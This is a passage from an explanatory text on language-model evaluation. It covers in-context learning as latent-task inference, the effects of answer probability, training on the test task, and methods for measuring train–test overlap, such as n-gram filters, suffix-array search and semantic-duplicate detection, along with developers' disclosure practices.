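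Sun and colleagues also built a harder test, in which each example combines five such biases. It shows how a model can fail by reading the task differently. In every pair labelled neutral, the premise gives a person with a unisex name and a mostly male occupation, and the hypothesis calls this person "he". The label is neutral because the person might be a woman, but many readers would take "he" to mean the person just mentioned. A model that did so and got everything else right would score 66.7%, since a third of the examples are neutral. Of the four strong models they compared, Claude Opus 4.7 with step-by-step thinking turned on scored highest, at 63.4%. Sun and colleagues conclude that combined biases mislead the models. That may be true, but competent models with a looser idea of entailment would probably get similar scores.

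| Possible cause of a wrong answer on HANS | Model fine-tuned on MNLI | Prompted model | Check for the prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misread the task | Unlikely, since training fixed the task | Possible | Define entailment in the prompt, or add demonstrations |
| It used an answer format that doesn't count | Ruled out by the classifier | Possible | Add up the probability of the permitted answers |
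| It prefers one label | Possible, and often the result of a learned shortcut | Possible, for reasons unrelated to the task | Compare accuracy label by label, and shift the threshold |
| It can't work out the entailment | Possible | Possible | See what remains after the other checks |

The format can matter even when the model has the relevant knowledge. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when one model became able to retrieve the same facts in several formats during pretraining. The model became competent at completing a sentence after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. It could not reliably judge whether a statement was true until the last stage of pretraining, which came after step 868,000. HANS asks for a true-or-false judgement, so a base model that fails it may still be able to use the same grammar in other tasks.

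### In-context learning as inference over latent tasks

Demonstrations helped MT-NLG without changing its weights. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suggest how this can happen. Knowing what kind of document it is reading helps a model predict the next token. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that has seen "Albert Einstein was" can predict "German" better once it has recognised this pattern. Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a latent concept, which for a prompt amounts to the task.

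A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" gives evidence about which concept is at work. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, each weighted by how probable the prompt makes it:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts

As demonstrations accumulate, the weight moves to the concept that fits them, and the model answers "Polish". The model acquires no new skill.

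How quickly this happens depends on how common the task was in training and how well the demonstrations distinguish it from other tasks. Suppose the intended task has a prior probability of 0.01, and each demonstration is four times as probable under it as under the alternatives taken together. The odds start at 1 to 99, and by Bayes' rule each demonstration multiplies them by four. After four demonstrations, the odds are 256 to 99, a probability of about 0.72. After six, they are 4,096 to 99, or about 0.98.

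| Prior probability of the task | No demonstrations | Two | Four | Six | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task that is a hundred times rarer needs only three or four more demonstrations. But if a task's prior is exactly zero, meaning it lies outside the support of the distribution, no number of demonstrations helps, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

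The account fits LaMDA-PT's jump in accuracy on film reviews once the prompt included demonstrations. It also suggests that if accuracy climbs steeply over the first few demonstrations, the model was probably unsure of the task. If accuracy stays flat, the model may lack the skill or the task may have had no prior probability, and we can't tell which from the learning curve.

Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions become optimal as demonstrations accumulate, under several assumptions. The model must fit its pretraining distribution exactly, and that distribution must be a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple kind of text generator. The prompt's concept must be in the mixture and distinguishable from the others. This last condition is needed because prompts join examples in ways that are unusual in ordinary text. In a real biography, for example, "German" is rarely followed by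 "Mahatma Gandhi". Each demonstration must therefore provide more evidence for the right concept than these joins can take away. In experiments on a small synthetic dataset, accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations, consistent with the theory.

How well this Bayesian account describes real language models is disputed. *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models to supply expert judgement for statistical models, cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which requires that a Bayesian learner's predictions not drift on average as it sees data drawn from those predictions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes transformers that handled classes of functions absent from their pretraining, which a Bayesian learner could not do if it gave those classes zero prior probability. Even if models are not exactly Bayesian, demonstrations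 can still raise a score by making the task clear.

### When the instruction or the task is outside the support

Real prompts often break Xie and colleagues' assumptions. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) distinguish two ways this can happen. An instruction is unsupported if pretraining never paired it with the intended task, even if its words were common. In their example, the Indian English request "please revert with the numbers" uses "revert" to mean "reply", but in a model's coding data the word mostly means "undo". A task is unsupported if it never appeared in pretraining.

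They cross supported and unsupported instructions with three arrangements (stated once, repeated with each demonstration, or worded differently each time) and add a seventh format in which a familiar instruction has occasional typos. For a supported task with supported instructions, they prove that with enough demonstrations N,

|M(y | prompt) − p(y | x, t*)| ≤ β e^(−αN) + ε

M is the model's probability for an answer, and p is the probability under the intended task t*. The rate α measures how well the demonstrations separate the intended task from its closest competitor. β includes everything that doesn't grow with N, such as a low prior. The last term, ε, is the gap between the actual model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and more demonstrations don't necessarily shrink it.

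The rate α depends on which demonstrations the evaluator picks. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so it doesn't help a model choose between Washington and New York for the United States. In the worked example's terms, the likelihood ratio between those two tasks is 1. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out "name the capital".

Bayes' rule can't use an instruction that has zero probability under the intended task. Tong and colleagues get around this by extending the evidence smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, through the space of numerical representations the model uses for words. If the extension stays finite, one strange instruction reduces the evidence for the intended task by a fixed amount, however often the prompt repeats it, and the demonstrations eventually outweigh that reduction. If every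 demonstration has a different strange instruction, the reductions accumulate along with the evidence from the demonstrations.

If the worked example included a single misleading instruction that divided the odds by 100, about three and a half more demonstrations would make up for it. If each demonstration instead came with its own misleading instruction that divided the odds by three, the net gain per demonstration would fall from a factor of 4 to a factor of 4/3, and it would take 16 demonstrations instead of four to make the intended task more likely than not. If each instruction divided the odds by five, every added demonstration would make the intended task less likely.

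The theorem explains how demonstrations could overcome an unfamiliar instruction, but it doesn't show that they will in a given model. The theory adds the extension, and the pretraining distribution doesn't determine its values, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. For a real model, the guarantee also requires a small ε, which the evaluator usually can't measure.

For a task with zero prior, the ideal predictor never selects the task, as in the last row of the table. Tong and colleagues point out that a model may still carry out the task if someone supplies a plan made up of steps that pretraining did cover. The total error is then at most the sum of the errors at each step, so ten steps with an error of 2% each could add up to 20%, and one badly learned step can ruin the result. Success on a task absent from training therefore doesn't show that the model can do more than combine familiar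 operations. Some researchers would call that generalisation and others wouldn't, so it helps to say whether the term includes it.

Their experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it:

- Models had to name the sport associated with a country. With eight demonstrations that fitted several rules, Qwen3-235B scored 20%, and with eight that pinned down one rule, it scored 60%.
- Qwen3-235B added three-digit numbers after 1 to 50 demonstrations in which the plus sign was wrong. When every demonstration had a multiplication sign and a sum as its answer, the probabilities for the correct digits gradually settled. When the wrong sign varied, they were still jumping around at high counts.
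- Llama 3.2 3B, after extra training on six-digit addition and the other steps it needed, followed a plan for seven-digit addition. Its confidence was steadier with a plan made of trained steps. With a plan that included seven-digit additions as steps, it did worse than when it answered directly.

The second experiment is the closest to a prompted evaluation. But nobody can verify that a multiplication sign followed by a sum has zero probability in Qwen's training data, and Tong and colleagues don't claim it does.

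### The probability of the answer matters too

So far, the model's uncertainty has been about the task. Even with a perfectly clear task, pretraining can affect the score through the answer itself. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, a later work led by the same McCoy who created HANS, apply Bayes' rule to answers:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is how probable the answer is as a piece of text. This should make no difference when only one answer is possible, as in decoding a cipher. But a model that hasn't fully learned the cipher gives some probability to several candidates, and then the more common sentence has an advantage.

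"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a short fixed procedure can solve. One was rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of scrambled, improbable ones. Its errors shifted the output toward more probable text. For example, it decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". When it could barely decode the cipher, it produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

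How common a task is on the web had a separate effect on accuracy. GPT-4 scored 82% on a cipher with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but 2% with a shift of two, which is much rarer on the web. It computed (9/5)x + 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, correctly in 33% of cases and (7/5)x + 31 correctly in none. It sorted words with 80% accuracy in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times less common in the C4 corpus. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending.

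The sorting results are the most convincing, because the comparison with numbers makes it unlikely that reversing an order is inherently harder. The corpus counts are only a stand-in for counts from GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do them. They used simple prompts and expected better ones to raise the scores.

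If a shifted test has less common answers than the original, a prompted model's accuracy may fall even if the inputs are just as familiar and the reasoning is the same. This confounder is easy to miss, but comparing the answers' probabilities under another language model would reveal it. *Embers of Autoregression* used GPT-2 for this.

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, weakened these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with a preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first such models. Its accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But it did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task until the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words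 to sort began with "i", it again did clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

o1-preview formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more thinking tokens for the second-letter version. Unfamiliar cases may thus still be harder for a model with a near-perfect score, and token counts can reveal this difficulty when accuracy doesn't. These scores are out of date, as o1-preview is from September 2024 and models have improved enormously since. The method of varying the probability of the answer while keeping the task fixed still applies.

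### Training on the test task

All of this treats the two losses as belonging to two kinds of model. In practice, developers mix them. If a share λ of the training data looks like the test task, the training distribution is roughly

P_train = (1 − λ) P_web + λ P_task

The training objective is pure text prediction when λ = 0 and task-specific training when λ = 1. Current models are somewhere in between, and evaluators rarely know the value of λ.

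Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They distinguish it from training on the test items and don't consider it misconduct.

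One study tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Every model was then fine-tuned on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This improved the older models a lot and the newer ones rather little, so the difference shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

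This could also happen if newer models were better for some other reason that fine-tuning happened to even out. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only older models and fine-tuned one side of the comparison on the task data, which produced gaps of about 9 and 22 points. Fine-tuning both sides removed the gaps. Training on the task can therefore create differences as large as those observed, although this doesn't prove that it caused all of the original ones.

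Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the effect of answer format on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The standard method for both is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no advantage under this method. When the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice with lettered options, newer models outperformed older ones by about as much as on MMLU. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice. Memorised questions can't easily explain the result, because the questions were the same in both versions.

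In the latent-task account, training on a task raises the model's prior for that task. A model with a prior of 0.01 needs several demonstrations to identify the task, and one with a prior of 0.5 needs one or two. The second model gets a higher zero-shot score even if both are equally skilled, and an evaluator could easily mistake this for better generalisation. More training on the task can also improve the skill itself.

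Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same task-specific fine-tuning before comparing them. This compares more fairly what the models could do with training, but it no longer tests them without further training. The method in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* needs less data. It trains each model on a single benchmark item and then applies reinforcement learning on the rest. The model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, differed before this training and were much more alike afterwards. This method also changes the weights, so an evaluator who wants to test an unchanged model can use it to diagnose task familiarity but can't report the result as a score obtained without further training.

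Developers can also tailor pretraining data to a test without adding anything that looks like a question. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores web documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples and trains on the highest-scoring documents. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the examples (a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical in direction). A search for copied test items would probably find few, even though the benchmarks determined which documents the model learned from.

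The same limit applies to checks on training data for agents. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meaning. This is a thorough check for reused test items, but the training tasks are meant to make a model better at working in a computer terminal, which is also what some of the benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, test. A model trained on these tasks could therefore be very familiar with the kind of task being tested, even if every test item is new to it.

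## Measuring how close the test is to the training data

Most checks on how close a test is to a model's training data look for reused test items. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines train–test overlap as the extent to which the training data contain the test data. Overlap can arise by accident, because developers scrape public test sets along with the rest of the web and many test sets reuse public text, as the reading test SQuAD does with Wikipedia. The developer of a commercial model may also store the test questions evaluators send to it and train on them later.

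An evaluator who has the training corpus can search it for text that resembles the test in wording or meaning. Other evaluators have to rely on the developer's own figures or look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the test.

### Looking for shared strings

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The usual check searches the training corpus for every run of n words in the test item. An item of L words contains L − n + 1 runs, and in the simplest version a single match flags the item. GPT-3's developers used n = 13. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* lists filters from later model releases, with n-gram sizes from 10 (DeepSeek-R1) to 20 (Claude Opus 4.5). For GPT-4, OpenAI compared strings of 50 characters.

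A reworded problem from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, shows how such a check works. In the test item, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Alice may only eat a cake that is tastier than all her earlier ones. The task is to work out how many she will eat. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data include the same problem in other words. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, these are the longest runs that the two versions share:

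| Shared run | Words |
|---|---|
| "remaining cake whose tastiness is strictly greater than" | 8 |
| "For each test case, output a single integer — the" | 9 |
| "integer t (1 ≤ t ≤ 500) — the number of test cases" | 10, or 12 if each ≤ counts as a word |
| "the sum of n over all test cases does not exceed 5000" | 12 |
| "integer n (1 ≤ n ≤ 5000) — the number of cakes. The second line" | 12, or 14 if each ≤ counts as a word |

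A 13-gram check flags the item if it keeps the ≤ signs, but passes it as clean if it strips them along with the punctuation. Either way, the longest shared runs are boilerplate about the input format. The original cake problem also shares a 15-word run, beginning "It is guaranteed that the sum of n", with an unrelated CodeForces problem about permutations. So the same check can match two different problems and miss a rewording of one of them.

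Short items cause a different problem. MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, includes the question "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." It has ten words, so the question alone contains no 13-gram.

Even a correct match doesn't always mean that a test question or its answer leaked. Zhang and colleagues looked at matches between various test sets and the Pile, an open corpus from EleutherAI. Some were leaked questions, but others were news quotations, stock phrases or long product names. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied GPT-3's 13-gram check to twelve tasks. In nine of them, fewer than 0.3% of items matched. The other three, including MMLU, had more matches, but these were in encyclopedic passages and didn't give away answers. *IronLLM* (2026) tries to avoid false alarms by giving rare 5-grams more weight than common ones and comparing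 the answers as well as the questions.

A baseline would help in judging overlap with the training data, because new text also repeats old phrases. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, compared the Pile with Reddit posts and scientific texts written after its collection ended. About 2% of the 10-grams in these later texts occurred in the Pile, and practically none of the 100-grams did. In the Pile's own validation set, which is supposed to be held out, a quarter of the sampled documents shared a 50-gram with the training set, and 2.4% matched it over their full 1,000 tokens. Holding out documents at random from a web corpus therefore doesn't keep copies out of the test set.

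### Counting strings of any length

For a long time, the size of the corpus limited such searches. The obvious method is to store a count for every n-gram, but a table of 5-grams for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and longer n-grams need far more. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid the table by using a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the corpus, ordered by the text that starts there. For the six-word corpus "to be or not to be", the order is:

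```
be                    (starts at word 6)
be or not to be       (word 2)
not to be             (word 4)
or not to be          (word 3)
to be                 (word 5)
to be or not to be    (word 1)
```

The suffix array stores only the numbers 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program only has to find the first and the last. "To be" occupies the fifth and sixth places, so it occurs twice. Because the list is sorted, each step of the search can rule out half of what remains, and searching 1.4 trillion entries takes only about 40 steps, almost regardless of the phrase's length.

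The index needs 7 bytes per token. Liu and colleagues indexed RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on a single machine, and counting a phrase in that index takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Their indexes of RedPajama, Dolma, the Pile and C4 cover 5 trillion tokens in total, and anyone can search them through a web page. Merrill and colleagues' RUSTY-DAWG is faster on large corpora but needs 29 bytes per token.

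Infini-gram can also retrieve documents that contain several phrases. The evaluator of the wind-farm notes, for example, could search Dolma for documents with both "gearbox" and "work order". The evaluator must still judge which matches count as leaks, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, an identical sentence may be contamination or a quotation that would also occur in real use.

### Searching by meaning

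To find reworded items, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, so their cosine similarity is high. Two puzzles about cakes can have a high similarity but need different solutions, so a person or another language model has to judge whether the closest candidates match.

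*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* applies this method to Olmo 3 to find semantic duplicates, which are training items that share a test item's solution or logical core but not its wording. A training item also counts if it poses a harder problem whose solution would solve the test item. The researchers embedded all the post-training data of Olmo 3 Instruct and a random 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data. For each test item and each of five training datasets, they took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of passages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of test item and candidate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

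Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest passages per dataset, and so did 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. Checking only the closest passage would have found duplicates for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems and missed most of the affected ones.

The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. The researchers conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds.

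False alarms could undermine that conclusion, because one false alarm among 100 candidates is enough to count a problem as having a duplicate. If a judge wrongly flagged 5.5% of unrelated pairs, and its errors were independent, it would find a "duplicate" for over 99% of problems that had none. The second judge presumably removed many such errors, but the published error rates are for the first judge. Two results support the findings, though: about 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain, and the first judge never flagged an unrelated pair as a duplicate on CodeForces.

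The definition matters more, because 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs were problems with different statements but the same algorithm, while 15% were nearly verbatim and 10% were paraphrases. A model trained on a problem with the same algorithm has learned a relevant technique, which many people would consider legitimate preparation for the test.

The researchers then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs:

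| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3, 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages probably understate the filters' effect on raw data, because Ai2 had already filtered the corpus and removed some of the easy cases. They do show that data can still contain many duplicates after passing through a standard filter.

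Results differed widely between tests. For MuSR, which contains murder mysteries with two suspects each, the researchers found no duplicates in the post-training data or the pretraining sample. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test in the data for Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning. Ai2 has since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in the stage before reinforcement learning, when the training data contained no duplicates, and then to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the duplicates.

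### Training on duplicates

To find out how much duplicates raise a score, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on copies or semantic duplicates of half of each test. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers. They then tested the model on that half, the other half, and a control test from a related area: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on the most similar non-duplicate passages in the corpus.

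| Test | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
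| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves but didn't improve on the control. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning the gain carries over to new items from the same test but not to related tests. Equal gains on both halves can't come from remembering particular answers, so the model must have learned how to do this kind of puzzle. This is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. The quality of the worked answers also affected accuracy. After training on exact copies, accuracy was 82.5% when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the answers, compared with 87.1% in the matching run with Opus.

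The other two tests fit the pattern less well. Paraphrases hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and a version that also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories lowered accuracy to about 28%. Many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles were in the model's earlier training data. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control score by almost 12 points, so the gain extended to a related test.

In these runs the model saw little besides duplicates. A further experiment used a more realistic proportion. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages are duplicates, as on MBPP, then each test item has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items. The researchers mixed duplicates of 125 MuSR items into ordinary fine-tuning data at this rate and trained three base models for ten passes. Compared with training on clean data, this raised accuracy on unseen items by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and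 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B.

The dose is realistic for each item, but the 125 items together make up 5% of the training data. The rate also comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are widespread, while MuSR had no natural duplicates. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten, about what guessing between two suspects would give (50%).

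The study's small scale also limits its conclusions, since the researchers searched only 1% of the pretraining data and fine-tuned models with at most 9 billion parameters. The controls are weak. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so a small improvement there would be hard to detect, and ARC-Challenge tests school science, which has little to do with logic puzzles. The researchers consider benchmark gains partly shallow but not illusory, and they warn against reading their results as a debunking of language models.

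### Comparing the model's probabilities with the corpus

A search for duplicates checks individual items, but a model can also rely on its training data by preferring answers that often occur there near the words of the question. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) call this distributional memorization in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* and measure it in three steps.

They first collect pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a test question and one from its answer, such as "capital of Peru" and "Lima". For each pair, they estimate how strongly the corpus links the two:

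P_corpus(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

If "capital of Peru" occurs 1,000 times and 600 documents contain it together with "Lima", the estimate is 0.6. They then compute the probability that the model assigns to the answer phrase given the question. Finally, they rank all pairs by each probability and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

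The experiments mainly used EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 at the best phrase length and grew with model size. On translation between European languages, it was never statistically significant. Larger models translated better, yet they also produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile. MMLU was in between. Its correlation was stronger for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions, and fell for both as models grew.

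The difference between trivia and translation makes sense, because no rule leads from a country to its capital's name, so a model must have been trained on text that mentions the two together. A model can translate a sentence using words and grammar learned from many different documents, and Wang and colleagues suggest that skill in one language pair transfers to others.

The translation result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it sounds. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so anything that lowers the correlation, including noise, counts towards it. The translation data had fewer matching phrase pairs than TriviaQA, so a real correlation would be harder to detect. The claim that generalisation is responsible for progress on GSM8K has a similar weakness, since the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of its problems.

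In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed a variant of the measure through the pretraining of several Pythia models. The correlation peaked partway and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising. Their variant predicts each token from the longest preceding context that occurs in the corpus, and in 72% of cases that context was four tokens or shorter. The later gains in accuracy therefore came from something other than short phrases, though the models could still have memorised facts from longer passages.

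This work grew out of simpler studies that counted single terms. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues reported that GPT-J, another EleutherAI model trained on the Pile, did arithmetic more accurately when the numbers in the problem were more common in that corpus. The finding was influential because if a model had learned a general procedure for multiplication, its accuracy shouldn't depend on how often a number like 24 appears in the training data. However, the finding was only a correlation, and common numbers tend to be smaller or rounder, which could also make the problems easier.

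Later studies have extended the finding beyond arithmetic. Merrill and colleagues showed that Pythia models predict the end of an n-gram better when the n-gram is frequent in the Pile. Wang and colleagues found that larger Pythia models did better on all four tasks tested when more matching phrase pairs occurred in the corpus. They note that more relevant text could equally help a model learn a general skill, so this result alone doesn't show memorisation. The sorting results in *Embers of Autoregression* are more informative because they compare two versions of the same task, one more common than the other.

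### When the corpus is closed

An evaluator without access to the training corpus depends on what the developer publishes, and developers may claim more than their method supports. *FLUX* (2026) describes an n-gram check of about 62 million pretraining documents against nine benchmarks, which found 243 documents that overlapped with 517 test items. The developers removed these documents and called the remaining data "contamination-free", although the check could find only exact and near-exact matches.

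The alternative is to test the model itself. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues describe several approaches:

- Completion: the evaluator gives the model the name of the test set and the beginning of an item. If the model writes out the rest almost word for word, it has probably seen it.
- Improbable words: a new text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely. If even the least likely words of a test item get fairly high probabilities, the model may have trained on it.
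- Order: a model that has never seen a test file should find its items equally probable in any order. If it prefers the published order, it may have trained on the file.

Some test sets also contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers filter the file out of training data. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the file. But many copies of test items don't include the string.

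None of these methods can show that a model was not trained on the test items. Most need an item to occur often enough in training to leave a trace, and a developer can fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) summarises evaluations in which the probabilities that modern models gave to texts in their training data were hard to distinguish from those they gave to other texts. Small changes in wording could also reverse the conclusion about whether a text was in the training data.

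Positive results can also mislead. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied the order test to four models and three sets of questions about medical images. Two of the twelve combinations gave a significant result, but in one, the test file grouped its questions by microscope slide. Neighbouring questions were therefore related, and a model could assign a higher probability to the published order without having seen the file. A separate signal, based on the probabilities of the question text, disappeared when the researchers compared it with an external baseline.

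### Who publishes overlap figures

Zhang and colleagues audited the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. All 30 had published scores on public tests, but only nine had provided enough information to judge the overlap between those tests and their training data. Ai2, EleutherAI, Together AI and BigCode had released their training data. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data beforehand. Three of the nine qualified only after the researchers contacted them. The audit counted developers without assessing whether their methods were any good.

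The large companies have not improved on this since. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 of them and concluded that none adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its evaluations. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer appear in both studies and passed only the earlier one. This doesn't prove that they became more secretive, because the index covers newer models and applies its own criteria. Zhang and colleagues also tried to get developers to use a shared set of benchmarks and scripts. A few showed interest, but most had no incentive to take part.

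Developers of open models have begun to publish far more of their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from an institute at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, accompanies the release of six models with up to 375 billion parameters, 21.6 terabytes of training data, and code for regenerating the data used in later stages. Evaluators can search this data directly. However, about 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens are synthetic, and some of the datasets consist of rewritten text. The researchers who ran the Olmo 3 search expect such methods to produce many semantic duplicates, so searching by wording alone will become less informative as synthetic data spreads.

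### What a low overlap figure leaves open

The meaning of an overlap figure depends on its denominator. FLUX's 243 overlapping documents are about 4 in a million, which its developers call negligible. The share of test items with a match is more useful for interpreting a test score, because 1,000 test questions would be a tiny fraction of a corpus of billions of documents even if every question were in it.

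A developer's search can also miss test items if it skips a training stage. The copies of ZebraLogic were in the reinforcement-learning data, so a search of the pretraining corpus would not have found them. IronLLM's developers search both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data, but they use n-grams for the first and embeddings for the second, so they could still miss a reworded test item in the pretraining data.

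Low overlap between the test and training data is not evidence of a distribution shift. If a researcher randomly splits 10,000 different film reviews into a training set and a test set, no review appears in both, yet both sets come from the same distribution.

A test with high overlap can still be useful. If a Wikipedia passage is in the training data but the question about it isn't, the test measures whether the model can answer new questions about a familiar text. Zhang and colleagues prefer the term "overlap" to "contamination" partly for this reason. They also want measures of overlap that cover whole tasks and subject areas as well as strings. Until such measures exist, an evaluator with access to the corpus can report the share of test items with a match, the search method, and the training stages searched. The evaluator can also print a few of the closest training passages next to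 the test items they resemble.

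## Writing test items the model cannot have seen

An evaluator who can't search a model's training data can still use test items that didn't exist when training ended. The model can't have memorised the answers to these items, but it may have learned from very similar ones, and a low score can have several causes. The conclusions an evaluator can draw from a new item depend on how it was made.

| Kind of item | What is new | What remains open |
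|---|---|---|
| Problem published after the training cutoff | The problem as published | Whether it resembles older problems, and whether it is as hard as they are |
| Problem written to match an old test | The wording and the situation | Whether the two tests are equally hard |
| Old problem with new numbers or names | The numbers and the answer | Whether the new numbers make the arithmetic harder |
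| Old problem with a changed condition | The method it requires | How much harder the new method is |
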